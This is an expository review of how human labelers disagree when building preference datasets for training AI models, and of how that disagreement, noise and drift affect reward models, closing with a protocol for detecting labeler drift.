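Agreement rates published in 2025 and 2026 range from barely above chance to almost perfect. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people to choose the more persuasive of two arguments, and pairs of them agreed only 56% of the time. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), people compared AI responses in conversations about dementia care and agreed moderately well. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people followed a fixed protocol with four possible answers and agreed often enough that the researchers called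 the task "objectively decidable". *TaP* (2025) had labelers compare ordinary AI responses and allowed ties.

The table below adds some larger datasets, including two that *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed. Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two labelers, and weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

| Source | Year | What labelers compared | Labelers | Agreement |
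|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | Contractors trained to match the researchers | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | InstructGPT responses | About 40 screened contractors | 72.6% |
| MultiPref, in Zhang and colleagues | 2024 | General AI responses | 189 people on Prolific | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, in Zhang and colleagues | 2024 | General AI responses, rated separately | About 1,000 crowdworkers | Weighted kappa 0.39 |
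| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 2025 | General, science, code and multilingual responses | Over 6,400 people, some of them specialists | Weighted kappa 0.89, after filtering |
| *TaP* | 2025 | General AI responses | Two or more people, 300 pairs | Nearly 80% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 2026 | Persuasiveness of arguments | People who passed attention checks | 56% (alpha 0.12) |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 2026 | Dementia-care responses | Three per pair, 400 pairs | Fleiss' kappa 0.52 |
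| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | 2026 | AI outputs, under a fixed protocol | Three people, 100 pairs | Fleiss' kappa 0.71 |

Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data has no row because the public dataset has only one labeler per prompt, according to the dataset comparison in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

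The table can't be used to rank the labelers by skill, because some comparisons are much harder than others. OpenAI researchers working on summaries agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% when one came from a model and the other from a person. A developer could therefore raise agreement by about 15 percentage points just by pairing responses that differ more.

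Converting between percentages and kappas also requires knowing how many answers were available and how often people used each one. In the study with the fixed protocol, all three people gave the same answer on 70 of 100 pairs and three different answers on 5, so any two of them agreed on about 78% of pairs (author's own arithmetic). That corresponds to a kappa of 0.71 with four possible answers, but it would be only 0.57 with two equally common ones. *PairPref* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which two people checked whether 200 pairs of test items met a requirement. One accepted all 200 and the other 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of pairs but their kappa was 0.

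Filtering can matter more than either. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three labels that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. If five labelers chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three would always make the same choice, so keeping the closest three labels would make random choices look like perfect agreement. HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset filtered in the same way, has a kappa of 0.878. Zhang and colleagues got 0.389 when they used all the HelpSteer2 labels, though they inferred people's choices from separate ratings of the two responses.

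Labelers can also differ in how strongly they state their preferences. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, kappa was 0.857 for multilingual pairs and 0.896 for general ones, but the multilingual labelers gave milder judgments. After adjusting for this, disagreement was about the same in both groups (this report's calculation). The two groups worked for different vendors, and the researchers suspect that one vendor may have trained its labelers to give stronger judgments.

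### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues found that labelers preferred opposite responses, at least one of them strongly, in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four people compared each pair. The figure was 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five people rated each pair. There were strong preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

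| Cause | What labelers disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
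| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake in a response matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

Three of the researchers then independently categorized 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, their alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. The percentages are therefore rough. Even a sample of 100 pairs would leave a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way around the 38% for verbosity.

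Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from people's individual preferences rather than labelers' mistakes. However, their categories mostly describe how the responses differ, and none covers labelers who didn't read carefully. The "errors" in the last row are errors in the responses, such as false claims. If a careless labeler picks at random between a long response and a short one, the researchers may well attribute the disagreement to verbosity. Categorizing some pairs that all labelers agreed on would show whether differences in length are more common in pairs they disagreed on.

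### Taste or inconsistency

Zhang and colleagues illustrate disagreement over verbosity with a MultiPref prompt that asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response discusses factors such as style in 356 words, while the second explains in 53 words that the choice depends on the person's preferences.

Suppose four labelers each compare a long answer with a short one once, and two choose the long answer while two choose the short one. The first two may prefer detail and the others brevity, in which case each would make the same choice again next week. Or all four may find both answers acceptable and pick whichever suits them at the moment. The labels would look the same in both cases because nobody judged the pair twice.

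Random inconsistency alone could produce about as many split pairs as Zhang and colleagues found. If all labelers had the same taste and picked the better response 90% of the time, four labelers would be unanimous on 66% of pairs (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) and split on the other 34%, close to the 39% in MultiPref. Three labelers would split on 27%, close to the 24% in HelpSteer2. These hypothetical labelers would repeat their own choices 82% of the time, more than the 68% for the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Zhang and colleagues left out splits in which every preference was slight, so real labelers would have to be somewhat less consistent than the hypothetical ones to produce the same figures.

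A developer therefore can't infer how much labelers' tastes differ from the share of split pairs. Having labelers judge some pairs twice would help, since the gap between how often they agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other measures stable differences. Without repeated pairs, researchers can still look for habits. MultiPref's labelers judged an average of 225 pairs each, which should be enough to check whether those who chose the short answer in the necklace example usually choose short answers.

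### Different reasons for the same choice

In another MultiPref prompt, a user asks what concepts to put into a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refuses, while the other calls the question "fascinating and thought-provoking" and starts to answer it. Zhang and colleagues put this pair under "comply or refuse", but people could choose the refusal for at least five reasons.

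One labeler may believe that AI systems shouldn't help anyone imagine political violence, even in fiction. This is a difference in values, because she is judging what the model should do for everyone. A second may find the enthusiastic opening irritating, which is a matter of taste because it concerns only what he likes to read. A third designs games for a living and recognizes that the advice is useless, so she differs in expertise. A fourth thinks the instructions tell him to penalize any mention of violence. A fifth made an error because he skimmed the prompt and missed the words "video game".

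All five labelers give the same label, but different things would change their minds. The fifth would probably change her choice if someone asked her to look again, and the fourth would change his if the developer clarified the instructions. The third might reconsider if another designer showed her that the advice works. None of this would probably change the first two labelers' choices.

There is little direct evidence on how much expertise matters. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that human labelers' scores matched those of domain experts about 70% of the time. Experts also disagree with one another, so a lack of knowledge may not explain the other 30%. To estimate the effect of expertise, researchers would need to know how often two experts agree on the same items.

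*HelpSteer3-Preference* required labelers of science questions to have a relevant degree and labelers of code to have worked as software engineers. Kappa was 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code, almost the same as the 0.896 for general questions. Expertise may still make a difference, because the specialists judged different material and the filtering had already removed most of the disagreement.

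### A consistent misreading of "helpful"

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Suppose a user writes that he hasn't slept well since his father died. Response A explains several treatments for insomnia, while response B mostly offers sympathy. The developer wants labelers to value emotional support in such cases, but one labeler reads "helpful" as "informative" and picks A.

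She will pick A again tomorrow and in three months, even if the responses swap places on the screen. Self-agreement tests can't detect her misreading of the instructions, because they only compare her answers with each other and the same misreading affects them all. In the earlier sum of the parts of a judgment, the misreading counts as stable taste. She may even look more reliable than a colleague who understands the instructions but finds it hard to weigh information against sympathy.

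Ghafouri and colleagues suggest detecting such misreadings by asking labelers how they interpret the criteria, or by looking statistically for items that different groups understand differently. A developer could also give a random half of the labelers a precise definition. If they disagree with one another less than the other half do, the labelers had been reading the original instructions differently. Clearer instructions can correct a misreading, but a real difference in values may call for models that adapt to different users.

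A labeler's interpretation of a criterion is wrong only if the developer intended a different one. OpenAI trained the people who labeled its summaries to match its researchers' judgments. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers instead let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit" and didn't select them for agreement, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). DeepMind asked labelers narrower questions, such as whether a response broke a rule against offering financial advice, which left less room for interpretation.

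### Demographic and cultural differences

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to gender-related prompts. Each person rated five responses on five qualities. The researchers estimated how ratings differed between groups while accounting for the other characteristics recorded.

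- Men rated responses 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did.
- Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.
- Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware and 58% more sensitive than white participants did.
- People aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did.

Given the statistical model, these percentages appear to be changes in odds, so the differences are smaller than they sound. If a woman had a 50% chance of rating a response above a certain level of toxicity, a comparable man would have about a 45% chance. Even the two largest differences, a 58% increase and a 40.6% decrease, would change a 50% chance only to about 61% and 37%, respectively.

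These are also average differences in severity, and a person's severity cancels out when they compare two responses. The study therefore doesn't show that these groups would produce different preference labels. Showing that would require evidence that men and women react differently to particular responses.

People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across the groups of women, men, liberals, conservatives, white participants and Black participants. A labeler's group therefore predicts her individual ratings poorly, and recruiting from only one group wouldn't produce consistent labels.

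Zhang, Milli and colleagues provide better evidence about preference labels, because they asked people to choose between responses. They surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts. The researchers had written or selected three of these responses to express opposing values or a balance between them. In each country, most people's choices averaged near the balanced position, but substantial numbers leaned towards religious and traditional values or secular ones, and towards security or self-expression.

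Some of this spread is probably chance. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 prompts, and about 14 of these concerned the two main value dimensions, or roughly seven per dimension if the prompts were evenly divided. Someone who chose at random among the three curated responses would typically end up about 0.15 from the middle of the 0-to-1 scale (author's arithmetic).

Ordinary preference datasets may hide differences in labelers' values because the responses are too similar. Researchers sampled four responses at a time from each of 21 models, and on average only 15% of a model's sets included a response expressing traditional values. If a user is grieving and both responses offer secular comfort, a religious labeler and a secular one may well choose the same response, but they might choose differently if one response offered religious comfort.

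People can also find several responses acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three responses to prompts about life in Malaysia. Three people judged the responses to each prompt. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had majority approval. The researchers argue that picking a single winner hides valid alternatives. For example, people might accept either 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia, as the year Malaysia became independent.

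However, the 79% is weak evidence for their argument, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two majority-approved responses (author's own arithmetic). The reasons participants gave are better evidence of distinct local viewpoints. The study also suggests that some apparent disagreement in preference labels comes from people who find both responses acceptable but have to pick one.

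### Asking labelers to check their own answers

Researchers can ask labelers to reconsider their labels to separate error from legitimate variation. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four people gave each of 500 items one or more labels and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who wrote it.

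In one item, the first sentence gave a price that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second gave the price as up to $5. One labeler called this a contradiction because 5 or 6 cents is not $5. On review, the same labeler rejected that explanation because the first sentence gives only the lowest price. The researchers counted a label as an error if the labeler later rejected all of their own explanations for it.

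Labelers upheld 88.6% of their own explanations, while a majority of the other three labelers upheld 82.8%. Removing labels that their own labelers rejected on review reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Instead removing labels that the other three labelers had rejected raised alpha to 0.69, but part of that increase is automatic, because removing unpopular labels leaves the ones on which people agree. The study used items on which earlier labelers had disagreed, so these rates may not apply to ordinary items.

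A labeler who misreads "helpful" will approve her own choice again, so a self-check misses her error. Her colleagues may catch it in a peer check, but they may also reject the choices of someone who understands the instructions and has unusual taste. In this experiment, people saw one another's reasons while checking their own labels, so some may have given up a defensible label because the others disagreed.

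Discussion may reduce disagreement between labelers. In OpenAI's summary project, Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers agreed on about 95% of comparisons after discussing them, up from 65% to 80% without discussion. Some researchers had presumably missed something that a colleague pointed out, while others may have just given way.

Some preference datasets already include the written reasons that a similar check would need. Labelers for *HelpSteer3-Preference* explained each choice in 10 to 50 words, and a dataset released by Zhang, Milli and colleagues includes explanations for 44% of its comparisons. A developer could show labelers these reasons weeks later, but would first need to ask them to choose again, because a labeler might approve a reason without still preferring the response. In Wu's experiment with switched responses, people wrote convincing reasons for choices they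 had never made.

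## What each kind of disagreement does to a reward model

Suppose 59% of the labels on a pair of responses favor A. Three imaginary pools of labelers could each produce that split, one through random inconsistency, one through differences in taste and one through drift over time.

In a lukewarm pool, every labeler picks A with probability 0.59. In a divided pool, 60% of labelers pick A with probability 0.95 and the other 40% with probability 0.05, which averages to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. In a drifting pool, every labeler picks A with probability 0.79 in the first half of the project and 0.39 in the second, which also averages to 0.59.

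A reward model that fits these labels perfectly learns a reward gap of log(0.59 / 0.41), or about 0.36, from each pool. The average loss is also the same, at 0.68, so a developer can't tell the pools apart by checking how well the model fits. They could tell them apart by collecting repeated labels from the same people.

| Pool | Share of labels for A | Self-agreement within one half of the project | Self-agreement between the halves |
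|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm | 59% | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Divided | 59% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Drifting | 59% | 66.8% early, 52.4% late | 43.6% |

A gap of 0.36 fits only the lukewarm pool well. It fits no one in the divided pool, where the two camps' labels would give gaps of 2.94 and −2.94 if taken separately. In the drifting pool it is out of date, because labels from the second half alone would give a gap of −0.45. The reward model therefore ranks A above B even though most labelers now prefer B.

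### Two derivations of the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry formula can't separate noise within a person from differences between people because either one is enough to produce it.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from labelers who never contradict themselves. Each response has one underlying score, r. Each labeler adds a fixed personal bias to each response's score and picks the response with the higher total. A labeler would make the same choice every time, so the only randomness is in which labeler gets the pair. If the difference between a labeler's two biases follows a logistic distribution across the population, the share of labelers who pick A over B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

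Sun and colleagues point out that the opposite assumption works just as well. Under it, all labelers share the same scores, but there is a new random error each time somebody judges the pair. If those errors have the same distribution as the biases had, the formula is the same, so a fitted gap can't show which assumption is true.

In both derivations, the scores are also in units of the disagreement. If A's underlying score stays one point above B's but the biases or errors become twice as large, the fitted gap halves. Two responses on a divisive subject will therefore get closer scores than two responses on an uncontroversial one, even if the average difference in quality is the same.

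The derivation from personal biases also assumes that a labeler's biases in one pair are unrelated to those in the next. Real labelers violate this assumption, because someone who dislikes long answers dislikes them in every pair. Such habits would reveal differences between labelers, but a developer who pools the labels without recording who gave them loses that information.

Researchers disagree about how much pairwise choices pooled across labelers can reveal. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that these choices can't identify hidden types of labelers, and that developers need rankings of three or more responses. Under stronger assumptions, pairs can be enough. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) describes a proof for populations of exactly two groups, each following the Bradley-Terry model. If there are at least five responses and a researcher knows how often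 each one beats each of the others, these frequencies almost always determine both groups' scores and sizes. Five is plausible because five responses form ten pairs, and two groups have nine unknowns (four score gaps each and the split between the groups). Four responses form only six pairs, which is fewer than the seven unknowns.

Preference datasets rarely come close to that. Sun and colleagues note that a response typically appears in only one comparison. By contrast, in a public ranking of 130 language models, each model had appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. Even large datasets contain few labels from each person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset of 240,000 votes on AI models from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each.

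### Random flips shrink the gaps

Suppose labelers would choose A with probability P, but a share e of all labels gets reversed at random, for example through misclicks. A label for A is then either a choice of A that stayed as it was, with probability (1 − e)P, or a choice of B that got reversed, with probability e(1 − P). Together these make

P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives P′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(P − 0.5). As long as e is below 0.5, the majority stays on the same side but gets closer to an even split. At e = 0.5 the labels contain no information, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that no learning is possible. The table shows the gap a perfectly fitted reward model would learn.

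| True chance of choosing A | No flips | 10% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.05 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.82 | 0.75 |

Flipped labels shrink the reward gap by the largest proportion when the preference is strong. If 30% of labels are flipped, even a response that everybody prefers gets only 70% of the labels, so no reward gap can exceed 0.85.

Collecting more labels helps the reward model learn the right order, but it doesn't restore the gaps between rewards. For nearly even pairs, reaching the same certainty as without flips takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels, where e is the fraction of labels flipped. That is about 1.6 times as many at 10% flips and 6 times as many at 30%.

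The size of a gap matters once the developer trains a language model on the scores. Under the formula with the penalty β, perfect training would multiply the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap / β), where e here is the base of natural logarithms. If β is 0.2 and labelers prefer A 80% of the time, the odds rise about 1,000-fold without flips but only 12-fold with 30% flips. A developer could compensate with a smaller β, but not exactly, because flips don't shrink all the gaps in the same proportion.

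The same formula turns slight majorities into large ones. If the language model was equally likely to write A or B before this training, a gap of 0.36 and a β of 0.2 make A about six times as likely as B, so the model writes A 86% of the time. In the divided pool, the 40% of labelers who want B then get it only about one time in seven.

Such a minority is mathematically the same as random error. With P = 0.95 and e = 0.4, the flip formula gives 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.59, the same split as the divided pool. A loss function that corrects for 40% flips would recover the 95% and so remove the minority's preference as if it were error.

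The formula also assumes that every pair has the same flip rate, but people probably contradict themselves more on some pairs than on others. Suppose 90% of labelers prefer A to B, but the responses are long and confusing, so 30% of the labels flip. Suppose also that 75% of labelers prefer C to D, and those responses are easy to read, so only 5% of the labels flip. The recorded shares are 66% for A and 72.5% for C, so the reward model learns a larger gap between C and D than between A and B, even though the preference for A is stronger.

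### A shared shift survives averaging

Averaging many labels reduces independent errors but not a bias that labelers share. If two responses are evenly matched and each of 10,000 independent labels is a coin toss, the share favoring one response will typically be within half a percentage point of 50%. If something makes all the labelers a little more likely to pick that response, so that its expected share is 53%, the observed share will typically be within half a percentage point of 53%.

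Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, whose hypothesis concerns labelers under prolonged stress, calculate how such a shift changes the scores. If the share of labels favoring one response in a pair rises from 50% to 53%, the fitted score gap changes by 0.12. That is tiny for one pair, but with a β of 0.2 it raises the odds of the favored response 1.8-fold. If the shift concerns a recognizable feature, such as a sympathetic tone, it recurs in thousands of pairs, and the reward model can learn to score that feature higher. Random flips would favor the sympathetic response in some of these pairs and the other response in the rest.

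Labels can also be correlated, which is a separate problem. People who work for the same vendor, follow the same advice and see the same kinds of prompts may make similar choices for reasons unrelated to the responses. If n labelers give one label each and any two of their labels have a correlation of c, the labels are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. With 200 labelers and a correlation of 0.1, that is 200 / 20.9, or about 10. Adding people to the same group barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1 / c. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 labelers in five such groups, whose labels are worth about 48 independent ones. The typical error in a share near 50% is then 7 percentage points instead of 1.6. A developer who counts 1,000 labels will be far too confident in the result.

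Correlation among labelers makes the average less precise without determining which way it is off. A shared shift moves the average even if the labels are otherwise independent. Recruiting from several vendors helps with correlation, but it helps with a shared shift only if the vendors' labelers haven't all shifted together. Nobody has yet measured the correlation among preference labelers, so the 0.1 is only an illustration.

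### Pooled choices rank responses by average win rate

With only two responses, the reward model puts the majority's choice first. With three or more, the result can be surprising.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeler was, when she judged the pair or which criterion she applied. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by the average share of labelers who prefer it to each of the others.

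*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the response with the higher average win rate gets the higher score. Training stops changing a response's score when the pushes from all its wins and losses balance. At that point, the response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate always rises with the score, so the response that wins more often on average must have the higher score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had the equality between predicted and actual win rates before Bradley and Terry did.

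In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, labelers fall into three groups and always pick the response that is worth more to them.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of labelers | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% of labelers | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% of labelers | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 65% | 25% |

A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of labelers prefer it to either alternative. But the reward model ranks B first, because 90% of labelers prefer B to C, which raises B's average win rate to 65%, above A's 60%. B's fitted score is about 0.15 higher than A's (author's own arithmetic), so the model predicts that 54% of labelers prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

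The ranking of A and B therefore depends on C. If nobody had compared C with anything, A would come first. Adding a second response much like C would widen B's lead. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so the scores can depend on how many near-copies are in the data.

Labelers could also exploit the rule. If the 60% who love A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 35% and A would come first.

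Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ranking responses by average win rate gives the same order as ranking them by average value if each response's value varies around its average independently and with the same distribution. Random inconsistency may come close to meeting this condition, but differences in taste often won't, because some responses divide people much more than others do.

One example of harm is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. A poorer student may need that information to be able to afford college. The reward model still scores it low, because each user's choice counts equally regardless of how much is at stake for that user.

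Developers may have reasons not to maximize average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable responses. Critics of the Borda count complain that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones.

Choices alone don't reveal average value. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the rest, so B is better on average. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so B is worse on average. If people always pick what is worth more to them, both populations split 50–50 on every comparison, and no method can tell which one produced the data. Asking again wouldn't help, because everyone would give the same answer. But if people contradict themselves less when they care more,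 repeated questions can help show how strong their preferences are. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per labeler are enough to recover the mix of preferences, under certain assumptions about how preferences relate to the responses' features.

The proof of the Borda result assumes unlimited data, comparisons between all pairs of responses and a separate score for each response. A real reward model scores all responses with one network, so improving the fit on some pairs can worsen it on others. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a linear reward model can rank one response above another even when every labeler prefers the other. The proof constructs a case where this happens but doesn't show how common such cases are.

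Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when labelers apply different criteria. They trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset, in which some labels mark the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The prompts usually reveal which criterion applies, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other criterion. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a harmful answer), with one safe and one harmful response in each pair.

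| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixed model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but gave the harmful response the higher score in a quarter of the pairs. This could happen even if every label was correct by its own criterion. It would also happen if labelers interpreted one instruction in two ways, though probably on a smaller scale, because the labels here were split evenly between the two criteria.

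### Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

Wu, who ran the experiment with switched choices, also measured how much random label flipping a reward model can tolerate. He used the same Anthropic dataset, with about 161,000 training pairs, and flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. He trained two language models on each version, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2-2B with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unchanged labels.

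The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when an estimated 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Both estimates come from a curve fitted to a handful of flip rates. If a reward model fit its labels perfectly, every gap would halve by the time 25% of labels were flipped (author's own arithmetic), so either Gemma's score gaps stayed larger than its labels justified or the curve is inaccurate.

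Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, fell only slightly. With DeBERTa it dropped by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were flipped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. This fits the flip formula, because accuracy depends only on which score is higher, and random flips mostly shrink the gap between the scores without reversing it. The models also became less confident overall rather than confidently wrong.

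Accuracy understates some of the effects of flipped labels. With 10% of the labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, though some of these differences would appear between any two training runs. The correlation between its scores and length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped, perhaps because length is easier to learn from noisy labels than quality is.

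A developer who looks only at accuracy could easily miss a corrupted dataset. Wu shows that statistical tests can detect corruption even when only 10% of labels are flipped, but the tests require several trained models or a clean one for comparison. He also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that selected the wrong response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by reading the data, months after the release.

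The damage from label errors depends heavily on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest score gaps (clear pairs) or those with the smallest (close pairs). Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, and DeBERTa then ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the original model. Reversing the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, with 23% of test pairs ranked differently.

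The formula would suggest the opposite, since reversing a close pair changes 55% to 45% and reversing a clear one changes 95% to 5%. Wu attributes the result to close pairs contributing a disproportionate share of what the model learns. If the result holds for other datasets, it is a problem for preference labeling, because people contradict themselves most when their preference is slight. However, Wu reversed every close pair, and an inconsistent labeler would reverse only some.

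Wu tested whether corrupted reward models pick worse responses in best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. For each of 200 prompts, he generated 64 responses, had each reward model choose from up to 64 of them, and scored the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. Selection by an uncorrupted model raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising with N, but this doesn't show that the chosen responses were better, because adding responses can never lower the highest score.

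*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds similar harm in language models trained on flipped labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. Another model judged the responses to 2,000 prompts. Models trained with 10% of labels flipped won 45.9% of comparisons against a model trained on clean labels, and those trained with 30% flipped won 34.5%, where 50% would mean equal quality. Accuracy again fell only slightly.

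Errors with a pattern do more damage than random ones. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a language model trained with DPO had an accuracy of 63.3% on the original labels. Random flips lowered it to 62.3% at a rate of 10% and 57.0% at 40%. When the flips depended on response length, a rate of 10% lowered accuracy to 51.7%, barely better than chance. Accuracy was slightly higher at 20%, so the individual figures are unreliable, but patterned flips did more harm than random ones at every rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also reports sharp drops in accuracy when the chance of a flip depends on the pair.

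Even so, a pattern is harmless if it doesn't affect which response wins. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on labels that also record how strong each preference is. Shifting the strength ratings systematically, as poorly calibrated labelers might, left accuracy on one benchmark between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered it to 80.4%.

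All of these flips are artificial, and none of the experiments measured human drift. Wu's flips are unrelated to time or to particular labelers, whereas if a pool of labelers drifted, the later labels would lean in one direction. His reward models are small, and he added his flips to labels that already contained errors. He estimates the existing noise at 10% to 15%, based on 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and labelers. If both groups made independent errors at the same rate, that agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%.

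Self-agreement doesn't convert directly into one of Wu's flip rates either. Leaving ties aside, the 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could come from labelers who have a stable preference but choose against it 20% of the time. If Anthropic's labelers were just as inconsistent, the dataset already contained those errors before Wu reversed any labels.

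## Detecting and correcting drift during collection

A developer has to plan for drift before collecting the first batch of labels. To tell whether a labeler's judgment of a pair changed between March and June, the developer needs her to judge that pair in both months.

### A collection protocol

1. Record who made each choice, when they started and finished, and how many comparisons they had already done that day. Store the version of the instructions and of the model that wrote each response.
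2. Give each labeler the pairs in a different random order, and let chance decide which response appears on the left. If the hard pairs come last for everyone, difficulty will look like fatigue.
3. Show each labeler some of her earlier pairs again after a day, a week and a month, with the sides swapped and without telling her.
4. Put a fixed set of anchor pairs into every batch. New labelers judge them too, so the anchors also show whether turnover has changed the pool.
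5. Give part of every batch to two or more labelers, and keep some of the same people from one batch to the next.
6. Compare early with late answers on dates, and against limits, chosen in advance.
7. If the answers have changed, find out why, then retrain the labelers, pause the work or relabel the affected pairs.

*ProactBench* (2026) shows why it matters to record response times and set limits in advance. Eight people compared pairs of AI responses, and most of them strongly favored the same kind of response. One person favored it in only 4 of 20 pairs and spent a median of 20 seconds per pair. A rule registered in advance excluded anyone with a median below 60 seconds, so the exclusion was not a reaction to this person's choices. It raised the favored response's share from about 80% to 89.5%.

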